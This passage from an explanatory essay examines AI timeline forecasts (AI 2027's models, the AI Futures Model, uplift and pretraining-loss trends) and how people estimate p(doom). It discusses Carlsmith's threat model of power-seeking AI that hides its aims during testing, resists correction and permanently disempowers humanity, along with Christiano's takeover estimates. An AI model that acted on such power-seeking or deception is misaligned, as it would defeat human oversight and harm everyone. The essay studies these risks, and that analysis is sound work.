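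Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of "years to decades" by the end of 2026 for software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results can be checked easily and with few resources. A forecaster who extrapolated from those tasks alone would conclude that AI was about to automate programming, or already had, but much of a programmer's work is harder to check than a benchmark task. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the solutions by recent AI agents that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

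### The two models behind AI 2027

Two timeline models accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. Both forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research much faster and more cheaply than a company's best engineers. Eli Lifland and his co-authors ran each model thousands of times, drawing new random values for the uncertain inputs each time, and collected the resulting dates.

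One model extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the length the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. The other started from the date when AI would match experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then added time for each remaining gap between doing well on that test and doing the real job, such as handling larger codebases and working with less feedback. The forecasters estimated the size of most gaps by judgement because there was little data on them.

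The time-horizon model attracted more criticism because of the shape of its curve. In some runs the horizon doubled at a constant pace, but in many others it grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. One reason for expecting this speedup was that going from one-month to two-month projects probably takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks. Another was that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches.

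In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger with a background in physics, titotal, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of the main objections was that this curve makes the starting point almost irrelevant. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less, all the doublings together take:

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it starts. The table below applies the curve to the same 2,000-hour target.

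| Present horizon | Steady five-month doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 50 minutes | 43 months | 30 months |
| 17 seconds | 93 months | 43 months |

On the accelerating curve, assuming that today's AI is a thousand times worse delays the milestone by only 13 months, so the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve and hardly at all on METR's measurements. titotal argued that the authors' reasons for expecting some acceleration did not justify this particular curve or the 10%, and showed that several quite different curves fitted the past data. titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared publicly did not show the curve in their program. The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, so even its "exponential" runs curved upwards.

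Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations. They said they would fix most of them and paid titotal $500 in thanks. They did not think the errors undermined their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and their overall medians hardly changed.

The criticism of the curve seems arithmetically correct to me. It shows that the model was weak support for an early date, but it doesn't show that the date was wrong.

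Lifland had already allowed for hidden faults of this kind by setting his own median at 2030, later than the model's output of December 2028. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate.

### The AI Futures Model

On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI research in stages. AI first automates coding, then "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, and may finally improve itself much faster than people could. Unlike a simple trend line, the model includes feedback at each stage, as better AI speeds up research, which increases effective compute and produces better AI.

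The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In the original version, this estimate was based on time horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They preferred coding uplift. They doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, but they could at least estimate the uplift such a system would provide.

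They also published a simple version of the uplift calculation. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the part that grows is the uplift minus one. If that part doubles at a constant pace:

months = doubling time × log₂((target − 1) / (present − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The part of the uplift above 1x must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The other rows change one estimate at a time.

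| Present uplift | Target | Doubling time | Months | Date, counting from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 20x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 5 months | 25 | September 2028 |

The arrival date depends less on the target than on the present uplift. Raising the target from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling, whereas estimates of the present uplift vary widely. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4x in spring 2026. These two sources alone give arrival dates from 13 months to almost four years away.

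The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, these figures mean that the part above 1x doubled every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later model was unusually good for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. If employees always exaggerate the part above 1x by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. But the two surveys are not closely comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

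One reader of the AI Futures Project questioned whether uplift can show when a company would dismiss its programmers, because an AI might make engineers 30 times faster and still be useless without them. The reply was that AI is taking over a growing share of the work, so uplift indicates how close it is to doing all of it. This is plausible for most coding, but a few tasks that only people can do would keep some engineers employed.

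Revenue is easier to observe but measures ability less directly. The project found that the leading company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It extrapolated this relationship to the revenue it expected when an Automated Coder arrives. Readers objected that companies can sell more of the same AI without improving it, and that competition can hold down revenue even as AI gets better.

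The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because all three use the same projections of effective compute and the same three people chose the parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland checked the simple uplift model before setting his parameters.

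Each author then adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Forecasters can also disagree about the model's structure. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, reduced the model to eight parameters and got 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. That milestone is more demanding than an Automated Coder, so the later date does not necessarily conflict with the project's.

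### The latest dates

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. The August revision moved the group's dates slightly earlier. These forecasts, like the later ones, assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

The November update made a much larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

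They responded by trying several methods of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone at which a company would do without human researchers.

| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
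| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method discards more than 96% of the model's runs and forecasts from the rest. That makes sense if the model is sound and the world matches one of its less likely runs. But a mismatch this large may also mean that the model is wrong or that the 1.7 figure is too high. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and threefold. When the authors also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They could not firmly conclude why the model had failed to predict the acceleration.

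The blogger nostalgebraist offered a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread started in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, about a year after OpenAI. If so, AI coding assistants may have contributed little, and there is less reason to expect the faster progress to cause further acceleration.

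Larsen, Lifland and Westover returned to the subject on December 2, but they did not publish new dates.

### When a trend changes slope

For each of these calculations, the forecaster must decide which part of the past data to extrapolate. Pretraining data that OpenAI published in November 2026 show how much this choice can matter. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen before, so a lower loss is better.

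*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, now at METR, also wrote the biological anchors report. The paper fits two straight lines to the models' losses, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a milestone requires loss to fall by another 0.156 from its level in December 2026.

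| Assumption about the slope | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to the old rate at once | 7.1 years | Early 2034 |
| The new rate lasts six months, then the old one returns | 4 years | Around the end of 2030 |
| The new rate continues | 1 year | December 2027 |

All three forecasters would accept the same measurements and target, yet their dates differ by up to six years. The steep line is based on only a handful of models released within a few months, so the data can't show which forecaster is right.

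The cause of the change would be a better guide. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is a period of catching up, and the middle row is closer to the truth than the last. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. The curve may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how the models split text into pieces, though he doubts that such problems explain the curve's shape.

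Loss also fails to capture much of what makes AI useful. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, OpenAI's loss barely improved, so anyone forecasting from loss alone would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. But Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% that October.

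The disagreement has now reversed, because loss has broken its trend in 2026 and the ECI has not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. For now, a forecaster who extends loss has a strong reason to move the date earlier, while one who extends the ECI has no new reason to change it.

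Even a correct forecast of loss might not be enough to predict when the milestone will arrive. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that better training after pretraining could turn one of today's pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher. In that case, the milestone would require no further fall in loss.

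## How people arrive at a probability of doom

Forecasters can extend a measured trend to estimate when AGI will arrive, but they have no comparable measurement for catastrophe, so a p(doom) depends on arguments about events that have never happened. Some people split the argument into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. Others add up the probabilities of several bad outcomes, and many pick the number that feels right.

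### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He estimated how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would escape human control and permanently take power away from nearly everyone.

He was concerned with systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system with a goal its makers did not intend would have a reason to seek power and to stop people from correcting it.

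The table gives his six premises and estimates, next to a set of invented higher estimates.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far | Higher estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 60% | 43% |
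| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 80% | 35% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 21% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 20% |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, is the chance that AI goes on to disempower humanity after it has done $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith equates that sum to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still far short of humanity losing control. For premise 3, he expected tests to expose many dangerous systems before anyone used them, but he also thought that some systems might hide their aims and that competition might tempt companies to use systems despite the risk. He gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mostly because specialised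 programs might be able to do the work instead.

Each of the higher estimates is at most 20 percentage points above Carlsmith's, but the resulting probability is almost four times as high. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 60% multiplies the result by 1.5, and raising premise 5 by the same amount multiplies it by 1.5 again. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's whole argument but is slightly more worried at most steps will therefore publish a much higher number and appear to disagree with him.

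In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Even with the first two premises set to 100%, his original figures for the others give only 9.9%, so he had probably also become more worried about the later steps.

Joe Carlsmith's original 5% estimate was less firm than the arithmetic suggests. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the EA Forum post that introduced his report, reports that pessimistic and optimistic inputs gave results from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. The 5% also covers only misaligned AI that seeks power, so the risk of people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe would be additional.

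### What long chains do to the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks catastrophe is very likely, rejects this way of estimating, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, described in the Alignment Forum's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to just under 2%.

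By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. That gap is stronger evidence against the 2% estimate than Trump's eventual win, since unlikely things do happen. A candidate who had survived four stages was probably stronger than Silver had assumed, and the estimates for the last two should have reflected that.

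Yudkowsky blames three mistakes that people make when they estimate an event's probability in stages. They don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough to reflect that the earlier ones have happened. They forget that the event can happen without some of the stages. They also prefer middling probabilities, which sound modest, and enough stages with middling probabilities will make any event look improbable.

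An invented example shows how large the first mistake can be. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either hard or easy, with a 50% chance of each. A catastrophe requires three failures. If control is hard, each failure has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Before anyone knows which is true, each failure has a 50% chance on its own, so a careless forecaster multiplies 0.5 three times and gets 12.5%. The correct answer is:

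0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

The first failure is strong evidence that control is hard, so it raises the probability of the second failure to 82%. The second failure raises the probability of the third to 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the right answer, so the method works if the forecaster makes the later estimates high enough. But few people would be comfortable assigning 89% to a step in an argument about the distant future.

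Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He noted that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's six-step and three-step versions both gave about 5%, which lies between those two numbers. Soares worried that the 5% mostly reflected the method.

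He also thought that Carlsmith should have applied the same method to survival, not just to catastrophe. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 more years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival, which makes catastrophe look likely. Carlsmith replied that survival might not require all three conditions. Humanity could get lucky with less than 20 years, for instance, so the calculation also needs a probability that each condition is necessary.

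Eli Lifland, who later worked at the AI Futures Project, made a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith had asked how humanity might fail to avoid a catastrophe. Lifland preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and he suspected that Carlsmith's framing led people to give lower estimates.

### Steps hidden in a single story

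Avoiding long chains can also mislead, because a short, vivid story can contain many steps that nobody has estimated. For AI to get out of control and kill everyone, for example, people must build a capable enough system and use it, and the system must then seek power, get past every attempt to stop it and do something fatal with the power it gains. Carlsmith argued that cutting an argument down to a few premises, or guessing the probability of its conclusion directly, can hide how much has to go wrong.

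In his replies to Soares, he said that some claims do have many parts. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone assessing it should multiply several small probabilities. Doing this well means dividing an argument where its real uncertainties are and making any common cause behind several steps a separate premise, such as "control is hard" in the invented example above.

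Readers of the draft report also disagreed about whether a low or a high probability needs more justification. One objected that 5% amounts to being 95% sure that AI won't permanently disempower humanity by 2070, which seemed very confident. Another answered that most events that specific never happen, and that the only reason to expect this one is an argument, so its probability depends on how likely the argument is to be right. A third said that good forecasters of world affairs often use chains of conditional probabilities, because people tend to overestimate the chance that a crisis will lead to something dramatic.

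Counting alternative routes can also push an estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* points out. If someone lists ten ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%, assuming they are independent. If each probability is really 1%, that chance is under 10%.

The number of steps in the argument seems to explain little of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares estimated all six of Carlsmith's premises himself and got about 69%, compared with 77% for the three-step version. As he had predicted, splitting the argument into more steps lowered his answer, but only by eight points, whereas he and Carlsmith were 64 points apart on the same six premises. Routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out do not seem to close the gap either. Carlsmith doubted that they accounted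 for more than half of the total risk from power-seeking AI, and if they accounted for exactly half, his 5% would become 10%.

This supports Carlsmith's view that people who dislike his conclusion mostly disagree with his estimates, whether or not they also object to multiplying them. Writing out six steps may still lead a cautious person to give each one a cautious number. Soares may have avoided this because he knew about the fallacy and was already convinced of the danger.

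The same argument broke out again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%. He listed five ways in which humanity might be saved:

| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
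| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better safety methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The probabilities of failure multiply to 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had estimated each stage assuming that the earlier ones had failed. Max Harms of MIRI objected that the blogger had still justified some of his numbers by general uncertainty about the future, which makes no sense for a specific world in which several safeguards have already failed. By the same reasoning, someone could give humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years and conclude that it has a 63% chance of dying out.

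Harms's criticism seems fair for the third stage. If ordinary training has failed to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than people had hoped, yet the blogger gives better methods the same 70% chance of success. Lowering that chance to 40% would double the final estimate to 5.2%. The blogger also has a reasonable defence that people can underestimate the number of things that must go wrong as easily as they can overestimate it.

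### Two looser calculations

Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered neural networks as Hinton did, gave a much shorter derivation to Australia's ABC News in July 2023. He saw a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade. He thought it more likely than not that AI, or people using it, would then turn that ability against humanity on a large scale. He combined these estimates with other inputs to reach about a 20% chance of catastrophe.

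The two inputs Bengio named multiply to more than 25%, so at least one other must have lowered his estimate to 20%. If he put the chance of a large-scale attack at exactly 50%, the remaining input would be an 80% chance that the attack succeeds. A timeline can also affect a p(doom). Someone who kept his other inputs but was 90% sure of human-level AI within the decade would get 36%.

In June 2025 an EA Forum user published a far longer calculation after debating doom with Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates*. Shapira describes the case for doom as a train with eleven stops, where passengers can get off at each stop by accepting a claim such as "AGI isn't coming soon" or "unaligned superintelligence will spare us". The user gave these two claims probabilities of 15% and 1%, and put a 50% chance on AI not trying to conquer the universe. He dropped one claim as a repeat of another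 and the last as irrelevant, then combined the rest in a flowchart and got a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040.

His published figure was 2.76%, because he then multiplied 30.63% by three further numbers:

- 0.75, because earlier prophecies of doom had been wrong
- 0.2, because superforecasters thought the danger was very small
- 0.6, because AI developers and governments did not behave as if they expected to die

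The eleven claims gave a probability of 31%, and three rough adjustments cut that by a factor of eleven. One reader noted that the adjustments had largely determined the result. Another pointed out that the organisers of the superforecaster study had sought out people sceptical about AI risk, so the participants' low average was weak evidence of what superforecasters in general believed.

The user also made a mistake in the arithmetic. He called his adjustments Bayes factors, which measure how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds of an event, not its probability. A probability of 30.63% is equivalent to odds of 0.442 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.75, 0.2 and 0.6 gives 0.040 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%. Without the adjustment for superforecasters, the answer would be about 17%.

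The user admitted that before he started, he had thought his p(doom) was between 1% and 5%. He said he had tried not to aim for that range, but he chose the adjustments after seeing the 31%. With this many adjustable inputs, an author can easily end up back at the number that felt right at the beginning. Because he published the inputs, readers could at least find the weak ones.

### Adding up different bad futures

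Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, took another approach in April 2023. He set out how likely he thought various bad outcomes were. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists his estimates, which include three different totals:

- a 22% chance that AI takes over
- a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that can make human labour obsolete
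- a 46% chance that within those ten years humanity has irreversibly messed up its future

The totals overlap, so they cannot be added together. Christiano gave enough detail to separate them into outcomes that do not overlap.

| Outcome | Probability | AI takeover? | Most humans die? | Future ruined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
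| Most people die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |

The "yes" rows in each column add up to Christiano's totals. He thinks a takeover would kill most people only half of the time, and almost half of his probability that most humans die comes from scenarios without a takeover. His own words could support reporting his p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%. None of these figures is strictly his probability of human extinction, because even "most humans die" leaves room for survivors.

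He also split the 22% by when the takeover would happen. He gave a 15% chance that AI built by people takes over, and a further 7% chance that smarter systems later created by that AI do. By his estimates, a forecaster who considers only the first generation of powerful AI would leave out almost a third of the takeover risk.

A breakdown like this avoids the problem of long chains because it adds the probabilities of different outcomes instead of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, but it does not explain where each number comes from. Carlsmith's readers can disagree with his 40% for premise 5 and recalculate, but Christiano's 15% for other ways of ruining the future is a single judgement that covers very different dangers, including mass insanity and unwise commitments.

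### Numbers without a calculation

Most people who give a p(doom) do no explicit arithmetic. They consider the arguments they have heard, how AI has developed so far and what they know about people's ability to handle dangerous technologies. Then they try out numbers, and if 1% feels too calm and 50% too alarmed, they may settle on 10%. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey had to give a probability but did not have to derive it from a chain of premises.

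Hinton called such estimates wild guesses and gut feelings on CNN in August 2026, Scribner reports. A month later he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% did not seem unreasonable, although nobody really knew how to make the estimate. He also said that it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). These remarks are compatible, because a person can think that a number is too low without being able to derive the right one. Someone who has lifted many suitcases can tell that one weighs more than a kilogram without knowing its exact weight. But nobody has experience of superhuman AI, so Hinton's confidence that 1% is too low needs some other support.

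A holistic judgement can include considerations that a list of premises leaves out. One reader of Carlsmith's draft could not think of a good writer on difficult subjects who trusted a probability calculated by multiplying estimates for six steps. The writers he admired combined many small pieces of evidence into an overall judgement. Carlsmith combined the two methods by trying to account for his sense that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and for the fact that most of his friends and colleagues worried about AI.

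Other people can't check an estimate given without a calculation. Suppose one person says 10% because they think AGI is unlikely this century but would probably be fatal, and another says 10% because they think AGI is certain and probably safe. News of a breakthrough should make the first much more worried and hardly affect the second. Readers can't see this difference from the 10% alone, but they could if each person showed a calculation, even one as crude as Bengio's.

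### Should these numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They see three ways someone might try to justify such a number, and think all three fail here.

Forecasters can sometimes use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, to estimate a probability. Insurers know how often drivers of a certain age crash because they have records of millions of drivers. There are no earlier civilizations that built AGI to use as a reference class, and it isn't clear whether the closest substitute is the arrival of a new technology, a war or the extinction of a species.

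A tested theory can be used to estimate a probability when there are no past cases. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth because they understand gravity and can measure the asteroid's path. Nobody has a theory of that quality about what advanced AI would want or whether people could control it. Carlsmith organised the argument into premises, but without such a theory he had to estimate the probability of each one by judgement.

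That leaves the forecaster's own record, but superforecasters earned theirs mostly on short-range questions, and skill at forecasting rare events is especially hard to test. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred independent disasters and none of them happens. The chance of that result is 37% if 1% was right and 90% if the real probability was 0.1%. A hundred questions are therefore too few to show whether the forecaster was overestimating the risk tenfold.

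Carlsmith comes close to accepting these premises. In the discussion of his draft, he listed evidence that would make him more worried, including mathematical models as good as those of climate scientists and forecasters who had correctly predicted this kind of catastrophe decades ahead. He didn't think the field had models that good, and he asked readers of the report to hold his numbers "very lightly".

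Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, put the criticism more bluntly in September 2026. He said that Hinton's estimate of 10–20% was based on neither science nor research, and that a scientist saying it did not make it scientific. In 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton answers that he was not making a prediction. He gives a number to convey that the risk is real and serious, and says that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

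The comparison shows that a rough 10% would be enough to act on, but not that the risk is 10%. A passenger would want to know whether the warning came from a mechanic who had inspected the car or a bystander with a bad feeling about it. Huang's criticism is about that difference, which Hinton's answer does not address.

A better reply is that people who refuse to estimate a risk still have to decide what to do about it. Carlsmith notes that actions often express bets about the future even when nobody has made a forecast. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, and a government would pay $1,000 trillion to avoid a certain catastrophe. (The figures are invented, and any price for such a loss is open to dispute.) The rule is worth its cost if:

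p × 0.1 × $1,000 trillion > $10 billion

This is true whenever p is above 0.01%. A government that rejects the rule because nobody knows the probability is still acting as if p were below 0.01%, unless it doubts that the rule would work or has some other objection.

The reply is most persuasive for precautions that impose little burden, like this one. Carlsmith, Bengio, Christiano and Hinton give very different figures, but all are at least a hundred times the threshold. Even if every figure is ten times too high, the rule is still worth adopting. The critics would have to show that the risk is tiny, which is as hard as showing that it is high, because there is no reference class or tested theory.

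Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when a policy is expensive and the decision depends on which number is right. Suppose the same government considers a long halt to AI development that would cost $10 trillion and halve the risk. The threshold is now 2%. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% would just justify the halt, but lowering any one of his five inputs by a quarter would reverse the decision. A person can act on a hunch of 2.6% in private life, but a government that stops other people's work needs reasons those people can examine, and a number whose author might have chosen 1% or 5% on another day doesn't provide them.

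## How the figures spread through forums, lists and podcasts

For years, the people who shared these figures mostly read the same few forums. They gave their numbers in comment threads, email interviews and informal surveys, usually along with their doubts and conditions. Most people now see the numbers in lists, which leave out much of that context.

### A sceptic's shorthand

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a LessWrong comment from May 2009 by Tim Tyler, a programmer who thought doom was unlikely. He meant doom from any cause, not just AI. He wrote that people had wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and he wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". One of his explanations was that frightening people gets attention. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had given civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century.

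He used the term again in a 2010 comment warning readers not to rely on estimates from organisations that wanted donations to save the world. Other users voted the comment down to −4. A LessWrong user who later searched for the term found no further examples from before late 2021, when the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion with MIRI. Shah may have heard it from someone, or he may have invented it again, since P(…) is the standard notation for a probability.

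### Interviews by email

People were exchanging numbers well before the term caught on. From 2011 to 2013 Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, emailed a standard set of questions to AI researchers and published their answers, which are now collected on LessWrong as *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*. He asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, answered 2018, 2028 and 2050.

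Kruel also asked how likely it was that badly made AI would cause human extinction. Legg replied that this depended on the definition, because extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Another researcher, Stan Franklin, asked Kruel to warn readers that his answers were "strictly half-baked", and XiXiDu's *Q&A with Stan Franklin on risks from AI* (2011) includes the warning.

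Legg's answers reached new readers after Google bought DeepMind, when the New Zealand website NZEDGE quoted from the 2011 interview in a profile, *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*. Wikipedia's table of p(doom) values now gives his estimate as "c. 5–50%", with the date May 23, 2025. That is the day a Wikipedia editor retrieved the row's only source, the 2011 interview. Legg gave the estimate 14 years before the date in the table, but a reader would naturally think that Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist gave it after seeing modern chatbots.

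### Aird's database

In April 2020, Michael Aird of the research group Convergence Analysis tried to collect all the estimates of existential risk he could find. Writing as MichaelA (2020) in *Database of existential risk estimates*, he bet that most of his readers had seen an extinction risk estimate from one informal survey taken at a 2008 conference. Apparently 13 people had answered it, yet he believed it had influenced his own choice of career. He expected the figures in Toby Ord's new book, *The Precipice*, to take its place for perhaps another dozen years.

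Aird worried that people would stay too close to the few numbers they had seen. He hoped that seeing many estimates would pull them in different directions and partly cancel out this effect. He also provided a blank spreadsheet so readers could write down their own estimates before looking at anyone else's. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, had already published a similar collection alongside an academic paper, and Aird combined its entries with estimates from elsewhere.

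For each entry, Aird (2020) recorded who made the estimate, when, what was being estimated, the figure, the source and whether he had read that source properly. He put most conditional estimates on a separate sheet. He also added a column of notes, without which some of the numbers are hard to understand. Ord gave about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, while a critic of his, James Fodor, gave 0.05%. According to the notes, Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe and did not want people to take his figure seriously. Paul Christiano's figure of about 10% is his estimate of how much failing to align AI reduces the expected value of the future, and Aird quotes him as saying, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

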